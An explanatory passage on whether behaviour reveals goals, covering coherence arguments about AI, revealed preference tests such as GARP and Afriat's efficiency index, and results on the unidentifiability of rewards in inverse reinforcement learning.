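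In later comments Shah added an argument that doesn't use the construction. In a world without chance, where an agent could predict everything perfectly, the theorem would require little more than transitivity. Any good argument that advanced AI is dangerous should work in that world too, but it would be very strange if a machine were dangerous merely because its preferences weren't circular. The argument must therefore need another assumption, and Shah thinks it is one about which outcomes the machine ranks highly.

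Shah still thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he bases this on facts about people and the systems they want. He also expects that an AI with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed with Shah's logic but doubted that the claim he criticized was the one Yudkowsky, the main proponent of the coherence argument, had meant. She read Yudkowsky as starting with an agent that already pursues goals and concluding that expected utility is the right mathematics for it. The claim is empty if any utility function is allowed, and she took this as a sign that researchers need a better setting for studying goals. She suggested allowing only rewards that depend on the state of the environment, so that "make exactly these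 movements" no longer qualifies as a goal. She also suggested requiring a short description of the utility function, which would penalize contrived ones.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, proposed a different restriction. Two histories should count as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe would care about the difference. Suppose a robot twitches in a random pattern. Probably nobody would care if it twitched in a different one, so both patterns belong to the same outcome, and no utility function can reward one without the other. This blocks the construction that picks out a single history. But the constant utility function still fits the robot, so Dai's proposal also needs a rule against agents that are indifferent to everything.

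Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had sided with Shah in the post that Dai was answering, *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Ngo compared two ways of defining an agent's preferences over time. If the agent has preferences over entire histories, the traveller may like going round in circles, and no behaviour is incoherent. If the agent has preferences only over states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, the traveller is incoherent. But this definition also rules out some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and no single snapshot shows whether they have succeeded.

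Preferences over states don't even solve the original problem. Ngo found three ways in which any behaviour could still count as coherent:

1. The agent may be indifferent between all states. A commenter replied that ties are rare, since a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never has two equally good courses of action. Ngo could therefore exclude widespread indifference, but he considered any such rule subjective.
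2. The agent may have odd beliefs, as the brick did about the bomb. Requiring "reasonable" beliefs would help, but there is no agreement on what that means.
3. The agent never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If those differences matter to the traveller, the three journeys contain no circle.

Philosophers had already discussed the third problem, and James Dreier suggested asking people whether such small differences mattered to them. Someone who says no but still makes circular choices is inconsistent. This test works, but it relies on what people say as well as what they do. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to use the vaguer notion of goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. In a note later added to the top of *Coherent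 behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo wrote that he was no longer confident in the two definitions but still stood by the broad thrust.

Other critics think the trivial utility functions are beside the point because real agents are shaped by processes that favour coherence. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that being describable as coherent from outside is different from being coherent, and that pressure towards coherence still acts on agents. A commenter on Shah's post made a similar argument about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The rewards usually depend on outcomes, and a program that goes round in circles achieves less and so earns less reward. Training would therefore remove a preference for circular histories, even if such a preference is logically possible.

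The reply to this comment was that the argument has two parts, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in certain ways. Training on outcomes may well be a good reason to believe the first part, but that reason comes from outside the theorem. The reply seems right, and it also applies to Kosoy's and Dai's restrictions. Each is an assumption about what an agent can care about, and neither follows from the mathematics of expected utility.

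### Choices that no permitted utility function fits

Ngo's difficulties are serious for an agent acting in the wider world, but in a shop or a laboratory a measurer can deal with most of them by making assumptions. Economists have done this for decades in revealed preference theory, which tests whether a set of choices could come from a single stable preference ordering. A typical test assumes that the buyer's utility depends only on the quantities of goods in the basket, that the tester knows which baskets the buyer could afford, and that more of a good is always better.

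Suppose a buyer has €9 to spend on fruit on each of two days. On the first day, apples cost €1 and pears cost €2, and the buyer takes 1 apple and 4 pears. On the second day, apples cost €2 and pears cost €1, and the buyer takes 4 apples and 1 pear. The costs are as follows, with each basket written as (apples, pears).

| | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | Basket taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (1, 2) | €9 | €6 | (1, 4) |
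| Day 2, prices (2, 1) | €6 | €9 | (4, 1) |

No utility function that increases in both goods fits these choices:

1. On day 1 the buyer could have had 7 apples and 1 pear, which also cost €9. If the buyer was maximizing utility, (1, 4) is at least as good as (7, 1).
2. More apples are better, so (7, 1) is strictly better than (4, 1). Hence (1, 4) is strictly better than (4, 1).
3. On day 2 the buyer could have had 1 apple and 7 pears for €9. By the same reasoning, (4, 1) is at least as good as (1, 7), which is strictly better than (1, 4).
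4. Each basket is therefore strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

Dropping any one of these assumptions would make the choices explicable. Without the rule that more is better, the constant utility function would fit, as would one that ranks (1, 4) and (4, 1) joint first among all baskets. If utility could depend on prices, the buyer might enjoy fruit more when it is expensive. If it could depend on the date, the buyer might like pears on Mondays and apples on Tuesdays. And if the buyer might not have seen the prices, a mistaken belief about them could explain the choices.

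With more than two choices, a buyer's preferences can also contradict each other through a chain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers both cases. A chosen basket is directly revealed preferred to every basket that cost no more at the time, and revealed preferred to every basket that can be reached through one or more such comparisons. Under GARP, if basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, x must cost at least as much as y at the prices at which the buyer chose y. The fruit buyer breaks this rule because (1, 4) is revealed preferred to (4, 1), yet (1, 4) cost only €6 when the buyer spent €9 on (4, 1).

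The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if the choices maximize some utility function that isn't satiated, meaning that some improvement is always possible. According to slides by Silverman (2015), this function can always be chosen to be continuous, increasing in quantities, and concave, so that an extra apple adds less utility the more apples one has.

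A buyer who passes shows how the theorem works. Suppose someone spends €6 a day at the same prices, taking 4 apples and 1 pear when apples are cheap and 1 apple and 4 pears when pears are cheap. Neither basket was affordable on the other day, so there is no contradiction. A utility function that fits is

u(apples, pears) = the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears)

The first expression is the basket's cost at day-1 prices and the second is its cost at day-2 prices. On day 1 the buyer can't spend more than €6, so neither the first expression nor the utility can exceed 6. The basket (4, 1) reaches exactly 6. The same argument applies to (1, 4) on day 2. The general proof similarly defines utility as the smallest of several sums based on the prices the buyer faced, with suitable weights and constants.

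Many other utility functions would also fit, since two days of shopping leave most baskets unranked. The test only has to establish whether any utility function fits, not which one is right.

### The efficiency index

A set of choices either passes or fails GARP, and a single contradiction is enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index in 1972 that measures how badly the choices fail. His method shrinks every budget by the same factor e, between 0 and 1, so that a chosen basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other basket cost no more than e times what the buyer spent. Fewer comparisons count when e is smaller, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains.

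For the fruit buyer, the other basket always cost €6 and the budget was €9. At e = 0.9 the reduced budget is €8.10, which is still more than the other basket cost, so the contradiction remains. At e = 2/3 the reduced budget is exactly €6. Each choice then implies only that the chosen basket is at least as good as the other, which is consistent with liking both equally. Any larger e brings the contradiction back, so the index is 2/3.

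Economists interpret the gap between the index and 1 as wasted money. The fruit buyer chose as if up to a third of the money made no difference. Someone with an index of 0.95 is within 5% of maximizing some utility function, meaning that cutting each budget by 5% removes every contradiction among their choices.

This makes the index useful when goals are unknown, because it measures how nearly someone optimizes a goal without identifying that goal. The tester never finds out whether the buyer prefers apples or pears, and two buyers with opposite tastes can both score 1. The measurer doesn't have to supply an ordering, as optimization power requires, and the index can give a low score, which the trivial constructions can't. However, it measures a weaker property than coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because a buyer can satisfy GARP in choices among gambles without maximizing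 expected utility.

One drawback is that the worst contradiction limits how high the index can be. If the fruit buyer went on to make 23 flawless choices, the index would still be at most 2/3, the same as for someone who contradicts themselves that badly on half the days. Economists have proposed other indices, which lead to similar conclusions in the large experiment described below.

### Power against random choice

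A perfect index means little if nearly everyone would get one. Suppose the fruit buyer's income rises from €9 on day 1 to €18 on day 2 while prices stay the same, and the buyer spends all of it each day. The buyer could not have afforded the day-2 basket on day 1, so no choices can contradict each other, and even a buyer who chooses at random will always pass the test.

The two-day test with reversed prices is only slightly better. If the shop sells fractions of fruit, a buyer who picks a point on each day's budget line at random, with equal probability, still passes eight times out of nine with an index of exactly 1. The day 1 line runs from 9 apples and no pears to 4.5 pears and no apples. Only baskets with 3 apples or fewer, a third of the line, would also have been affordable on day 2. Likewise, a third of the day 2 line would have been affordable on day 1. A contradiction requires both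 choices to fall in these thirds, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The economist Stephen Bronars suggested in the 1980s that testers routinely calculate this kind of figure. They would simulate random choices from the budgets that people actually faced and count how often the simulated choices violate GARP. That frequency is the test's power against random choice, which is 0 in the first example and 1/9 in the second. Power grows with the number of choices and with how often the budget lines cross. Twenty-five budgets form 300 pairs, and any crossing pair can produce a contradiction.

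Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, built this correction into the score. They point out that when data pass, it is hard to know whether the theory has succeeded or almost any data would have passed. They use Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. In the two-day test, a buyer who passes scores only 1 − 8/9, or 0.11, and a buyer who fails scores −0.89. In the test with constant prices, everyone passes and scores 0. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large panel survey of Spanish consumers and found that it can radically change the assessment of how well the theory performs.

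The same correction would deal with trivial utility functions. If every utility function is allowed, every possible choice passes, so the measure gives the brick, the reward seeker and every other agent a score of 0.

### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran the largest of the experiments considered here, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They recruited 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. Each participant made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts by clicking on a budget line. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and then one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account.

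A line might run from 80 points in account x to 40 points in account y, for example. Putting everything into x gives an even chance of €20 or nothing. Splitting the points equally puts about 27 in each account and guarantees €6.67. A cautious person and a gambler will choose differently, and neither is wrong, but each one's choice on this line limits what they can consistently choose on others. The computer drew the lines at random, with at least one end at 50 points or more and neither above 100. Choi and colleagues report that the lines were numerous and varied enough for a powerful test.

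The mean efficiency index was 0.881, so on average one has to cut a participant's budgets by about 12% to remove all contradictions. According to Silverman, one of the four experimenters, the median was 0.930, and a quarter of participants scored an almost perfect 0.998 or more. A tenth scored 0.676 or less, about as low as the fruit buyer's score.

In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, made 50 choices of the same kind, and their mean index was 0.954. People have more opportunities to contradict themselves in 50 choices than in 25, so the gap in consistency between the two groups is probably larger than the difference between their mean indices.

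In the Dutch sample, Choi and colleagues found lower scores among people with low incomes (by 3.3 percentage points), people with less education (2.6), women (2.4) and older people (5.1). The index correlated only weakly (0.113) with willingness to take risks. This is reassuring because the index is supposed to ignore people's goals, and a taste for risk is part of those goals.

The index also predicted household wealth. Households in which the person responsible for the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth, after adjustments for income, education and other characteristics. In the main analysis of 517 households, the estimate was 18%, but it was fairly imprecise, and it was significant only at the 10% level when the researchers analysed wealth in euros instead of its logarithm. They interpret the link as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions.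 A correlation can't establish that, but this one barely changed when they added measures of past income, and it would be harder to explain if the index measured only careless clicking.

### What the index takes for granted

The tester hasn't identified the participant's goal but has still assumed a good deal about it, above all that more is better. Suppose a shopper, similar to the reward avoider, has to spend €9 a day and wants to bring home as little fruit as possible. The shopper buys 4.5 pears on day 1 and 4.5 apples on day 2, all at €2 each. These are the smallest baskets €9 can buy on those days. But each basket would have cost only €4.50 on the other day, so the efficiency index is 1/2, lower than the confused fruit buyer's. The shopper optimizes perfectly but scores poorly because the tester ruled out its goal by assuming that more is better.

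The assumption that only quantities matter can also fail. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may score low because they miscalculate, click in the wrong place or use rules of thumb to save effort, or because some other factor, such as a changing point of reference, alters what they want from one round to the next. Someone whose goals change between rounds can pursue each of them flawlessly and still look inconsistent, and the index doesn't distinguish this from incompetence.

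A high score doesn't prove skill either. The experiment shows participants all their options on a screen, so it doesn't test whether they can discover options or carry out a plan. They can also be consistent in a way that costs them money. Someone who always puts every point into account x maximizes the utility function "points in x" and scores exactly 1. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever points in x are more expensive, this person might, for example, accept an even chance of 40 points when an even chance of 80 was available.

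To check for this, Choi and colleagues assumed that if both accounts are equally likely to pay, swapping them should make no difference to the participant. They added to each person's 25 choices the 25 mirror images with the accounts exchanged, and calculated the index for all 50. The mean fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always chose the same end of the line, so most of the drop comes from less extreme cases, in which people sometimes put fewer points into the cheaper account.

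The mirror test detects more mistakes because it relies on a stronger assumption about what a sensible person wants. Without it, a device that always selected the x end of the line would get a perfect score, higher than most people in the experiment.

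## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from competence

The efficiency index assumes that buyers prefer more to less. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants, but it needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. It usually assumes that the agent acts optimally, or at least chooses better actions more often than worse ones. People have biases that systematically violate this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without any assumption about an agent's rationality, its behaviour fits every possible goal. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

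### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function, here with values between −1 and 1, and p is its planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory. For example, a strong chess player's planner returns a policy that plays well if the reward is for checkmating the opponent, and one that loses on purpose if the reward is for being checkmated.

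A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly this behaviour when given that reward function. The measurer wants to find R. To set aside the problem of limited data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the measurer knows the complete policy and how the environment works. The measurer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching the agent for longer.

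Their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's second half is that any planner able to produce π does so for at least one reward function, which is true by the definition of "able to produce".

The measurer therefore can't rule out any reward function. Building a utility function to fit a history means assuming the agent is perfectly rational and adjusting its goal to match what it did. Here the measurer can start with any goal, including a sensible one, and adjust the planner to match the behaviour instead.

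### The player who always loses

Consider a game in which an opponent holds up one or two fingers and the player then does the same. The player wins the round if the numbers match. One player sees the opponent's hand clearly and shows the other number in all ten rounds. This policy has at least three explanations:

- The player wants to lose and is perfect at it. The planner is greedy, which means that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.
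- The player wants to win and is as bad as possible at it. The planner is anti-greedy, which means that it picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.
- The player has no goal. The reward is always 0, and the planner is indifferent, which means that it returns this policy for every reward function.

The table compares the player with someone who chooses at random and so loses five rounds on average.

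| Explanation | Reward collected | Average for random play | Gain over random play | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled at losing | 10 | 5 | +5 | 10 bits |
| As bad as possible at winning | −10 | −5 | −5 | 0 bits |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

A random player loses all ten rounds about once in a thousand games, so this result is worth 10 bits of optimization power if losing is the goal. If winning is the goal, it is the worst possible result and is worth 0 bits. The gain over random play is the highest possible, the lowest possible or zero, depending on whether the player's goal is to lose, to win or neither. Optimization power is zero in both of the last two cases because it can't be negative.

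Armstrong and Mindermann build the same three pairs for any policy π. Their reward function R_π, which comes from Rohin Shah's construction, gives 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner with R_π, the anti-greedy planner with −R_π, and the indifferent planner with zero reward all produce π, and they call these pairs degenerate. In the finger game, R_π is a natural goal because every mismatch is a loss, but in chess nobody would accept it as a description of what a player wants.

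A player who couldn't see the opponent's hand would win about half the time, so the choices of a player who loses every round must depend on what the opponent shows. But someone who wrongly thought that a mismatch wins would play the same way. If the measurer explains the rules and the player still loses every round, the player may want to lose or may not believe the explanation.

### Why more observation need not help

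In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two other, less troublesome kinds of ambiguity for agents that always act optimally.

One ambiguity comes from the scale of the rewards. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent behaves the same as it would with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, whatever the environment. As with utilities, the unit and the zero point don't matter, so the measurer can set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Amin and Singh put constant rewards in the same category. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out, and they therefore require a method to find the reward function only if it isn't constant.

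The other comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. Suppose a rat in a maze always turns left, towards some cheese next to a warm lamp. It may want the food or the warmth, and moving the lamp away from the cheese will show which. Amin and Singh prove that if the tester can choose any rules for how actions lead from one state to another, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible.

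The proof assumes that the rat is optimal, so it does not cover a rat whose rationality is unknown. If the rat follows the cheese when the tester moves it, the rat may want cheese, or it may want to avoid cheese and be very bad at doing so. Both explanations also fit whatever the rat does in each new maze. More mazes can help if the tester assumes that the rat is reasonably competent and plans the same way everywhere, but those assumptions have to come from outside the experiment.

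### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose an assistant takes over from the losing player and tries to serve the player's goal without knowing what it is. The assistant's regret is the difference between the reward that the best policy would earn and the reward that the assistant earns, according to the player's true reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy π the assistant follows,

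max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

There is always some reward function for which the assistant's regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to inferring goals. Since every reward function is compatible with the player's behaviour, observing that behaviour can't rule out one that gives the assistant this much regret.

The bound follows from comparing a reward function with its negative:

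1. Choose the reward function R with the largest gap between the best and worst total that any policy can earn. This gap is the largest possible regret.
2. If R is the true reward function, the assistant's regret is the best total minus the assistant's total.
3. If −R is the true reward function, the regret is the assistant's total minus the worst total, both measured by R.
4. These two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

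In the finger game, let R be 1 for each lost round and −1 for each win, so totals run from −10 to 10 and the largest possible regret is 20. An assistant who always loses has a regret of 0 if the player wants to lose and 20 if the player wants to win. An assistant who tosses a coin in every round has an expected regret of 10 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, published its peer reviews. One reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved essentially this result, and advised emphasizing the paper's argument about simplicity, which was new.

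### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its reward function looks like a trick, and Occam's razor seems a natural way to exclude it. The measurer could weight pairs as Legg and Hutter weight environments, halving the weight for every extra bit of program length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs do well on this test:

1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with π. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π needs hardly any more code than the pair.
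2. A few more lines turn the program for π into a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner is "ignore the reward function and run π". R_π is "run π and return 1 if this is the action it takes, otherwise 0". The greedy planner is a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The length of the program needed for each pair depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for a person's true planner and reward function while every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, which means that converting a compatible pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or into its opposite, never adds more than c bits. They show in Proposition 7 that, in a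 c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.

This follows almost immediately from the definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that ordinary languages are reasonable for a small c. That claim is easy to believe because the conversions are short in any common language. But what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave the acceptable size of c to intuition.

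Proposition 8 concerns the opposite pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. The two minus signs then cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, so is (−p, −R), and in a reasonable language the lengths of their descriptions differ by at most c bits. In the finger game, "choose the action that loses" and "avoid the action that wins" are about equally simple. This proposition is a bigger problem than the one about degenerate pairs because it also applies to realistic explanations. For any detailed account of someone's goals and biases, there is a similarly simple account in which they have the opposite goals and fail to achieve any of them.

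Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Penalizing slow programs leaves the indifferent planner as attractive as before, since it takes about as long to run as π itself. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to run π once for every available action, but a shortcut removes most of this extra time if planners have access to the reward function's code. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple fails because each degenerate pair has at least one simple part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet this requirement.

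### What remains a conjecture

The two propositions don't show that simplicity favours the wrong explanation. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but the true pair might be the minimum. If each extra bit halves a pair's weight, a pair that is 30 bits shorter than another has about a billion times its weight. A degenerate pair within c bits of the simplest could therefore have far less weight than the true pair, unless c is tiny. The same NeurIPS reviewer made a similar point about the submitted version, in which the number of pairs that might be simpler than the degenerate ones grew exponentially with a constant that could be large.

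The paper's argument therefore also depends on its Conjecture 9, that a pair people would call reasonable is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this, and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about biases. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A pair that treats this as a bias must specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choice is rational in standard gambling puzzles. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. So knowing someone's complete policy would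 not be enough to determine which explanation a judge would call reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour.

The reasonable pair may still be the simplest one that produces the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it may work by pursuing human goals with human biases. A degenerate pair would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. A similar argument would also count against ordinary physical laws, since one can always "explain" the history of the universe by laws that list every event. But that is no reason to doubt that ordinary laws are simpler.

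The best answer is that a reasonable pair must both produce the behaviour and determine, for every situation, how far that behaviour falls short of the agent's goal. A program that only predicts behaviour can leave out the shortfall. Including it makes the pair longer unless there is a simple way to calculate it from the behaviour. Nobody has found one, which is fairly weak evidence for the conjecture. The reviewer found the explanation of a similar assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Vanessa Kosoy, who proposes that a goal should be simpler than the behaviour it explains, disagrees with the result.

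The opposite pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. A prior could favour one sign over the other, since ten extra bits for the minus signs would mean odds of about a thousand to one against that version. But which version needs the extra bits depends on the language used to describe rewards and planners, not on what the agent wants.

### Assumptions that people share

People infer each other's goals all the time, and their conclusions often agree. If a friend misses a train, most people blame poor planning rather than a secret wish to stay at home. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. One is that an agent is usually fairly good at getting what it wants.

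Reasonable assumptions can still lead to conflicting conclusions. If players usually want to win, the losing player is very bad at the game, but if players who can see the opponent's hand are usually competent, the same player is trying to lose and is good at it. We can't tell from the ten rounds which assumption to give up.

Looking inside an agent may help to tell its goals from its competence. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think he has the tens because he seems so confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but the first algorithm estimates the odds from the cards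 and the second from Bob's behaviour.

Reading the algorithm would then reveal Alice's goal if a variable named "probability of winning" really represents the probability of winning. In a human brain, the measurer would first have to work out which activity represents what. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would also reveal her goal if she is competent, but that again assumes something about her planner.

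### Learning the planner from data

One could try to learn an agent's biases instead of assuming particular ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. The agents moved through randomly generated 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and an agent could slip sideways on any move.

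Shah and colleagues made six agents, one optimal and five biased. Two of the biased agents discounted the future in a way that makes nearby rewards tempting, and one of those two planned around this weakness. A third saw only a few steps ahead. The fourth was too confident that its moves would succeed, and the fifth was not confident enough. The researchers also made a noisy version of each agent, which chose worse actions some of the time, for a total of twelve.

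Theorem 1 rules out learning the planner with no assumptions, so the researchers assumed that each agent plans in the same way in all mazes. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always maximizes R looks the same as one that always minimizes −R. They therefore tested two methods, each with a further assumption. The first assumed that the true rewards were known for 7,000 mazes, learned the planner from these, and used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second used no known rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. It started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together.

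Each method's score is the share of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally with the rewards that method inferred. The last two columns of the table below show averages of the results reported for individual agents.

| Method | All twelve agents | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| Assume the agent is noisily rational | 80% | 75% | 85% |
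| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 72% | 96% | 48% |

The first five methods use a neural network that only approximates planning, while the last plans exactly. With the optimal agent, the exact planner earned 98% of the maximum and the method with known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion is reasonable for agents without noise, but with noisy agents the exact planner does much worse than either learned planner that had an extra assumption, because its own assumption about the agent is wrong.

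The method with no assumption about competence earned 2.6% of the maximum for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what the agent did. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. It also gave the best predictions for all the noiseless biased agents. Theorem 1 would lead one to expect this, since a planner can predict behaviour well even when its reward function is useless.

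The experiment used no human data, and its agents were much simpler than people. People's biases probably also vary between kinds of task, which would undermine the assumption that they plan the same way in all of them.

### What behaviour reveals once the measurer assumes a planner

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner and then infers the agent's reward from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes one such system, which inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This result doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because a system can predict which route a commuter will take without identifying the reason for the choice.

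Researchers often assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward it can expect after that action. Under this assumption, how often the agent makes mistakes reveals how much better one action is than another. If it turns left 73% of the time and right 27%, going left is worth about one point more, because ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. An optimal agent would always turn left, so its choices would not reveal whether the difference was one point or a thousand.

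But this calculation also assumes a particular amount of noise. Doubling all the rewards and halving the agent's sensitivity to them leaves every probability unchanged. So an agent that cares a lot but is careless behaves exactly like one that cares less and is more careful.

Even with the noise level fixed, many reward functions produce the same policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting theorem, which is that behaviour identifies the reward function only up to a "potential", a number Φ(s) for each state s. The following reward functions all lead to the same behaviour:

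r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at a railway station and 0 everywhere else. A traveller then gains 5 points on reaching the station and loses them on leaving, so a detour through the station adds no points overall.

The difference can matter if the environment changes. Suppose the 5 points belong to the action "take the left road", which used to lead to the station. If the council reroutes the road to bypass the station, the traveller still gets the 5 points but never has to give them back. Two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well now predict different behaviour. Researchers can pick a single reward function by adding a rule, for example that one action always earns zero, but they can't use behaviour in the old environment to check whether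 the rule is true.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterizes the ambiguity that remains about the reward function given several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. It also analyses how this ambiguity affects uses of the reward function. That matters for measuring optimization because rescaling the rewards by a positive constant doesn't affect optimization power, but reversing them can turn the highest score into the lowest.

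The ambiguity can be worse when several agents interact. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers a player who responds to another and whose reward function has d unknown parameters. If this player has d or fewer actions, a single pair of policies can't determine the rewards. The paper also shows that it can be impossible, from one fixed pair of policies, to find even a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

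All these results depend on having the right planner. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. A program that attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied errors of this kind in a series of papers that includes *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

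Irrationality can even make goals easier to infer if the measurer knows what form it takes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from this choice. An optimist risks heading for the larger reward. But an observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would have to explain the risky move by a different reward function.

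### Predicting actions in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well behaviour in one setting predicts an agent's decisions in another. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, that the observer can see how much utility each decision produced, and that the agent has accurate beliefs about what its decisions do in the familiar setting. Even under these generous assumptions, the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about situations that neither of them has seen.

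The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. A helps half of these patients and B helps all of them. Each treatment helps a third of the remaining 60%. In the new setting, doctors also give every patient a second drug that brings their blood pressure to the good level, and the observer wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer.

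This depends on what the AI believes about the 60%, whom nobody has seen with good blood pressure. A might help none of them or all of them, so its overall success rate could be from 20% to 80%. B's could be from 40% to 100%. The AI may believe that A is better by up to 40 percentage points or that B is better by up to 80, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

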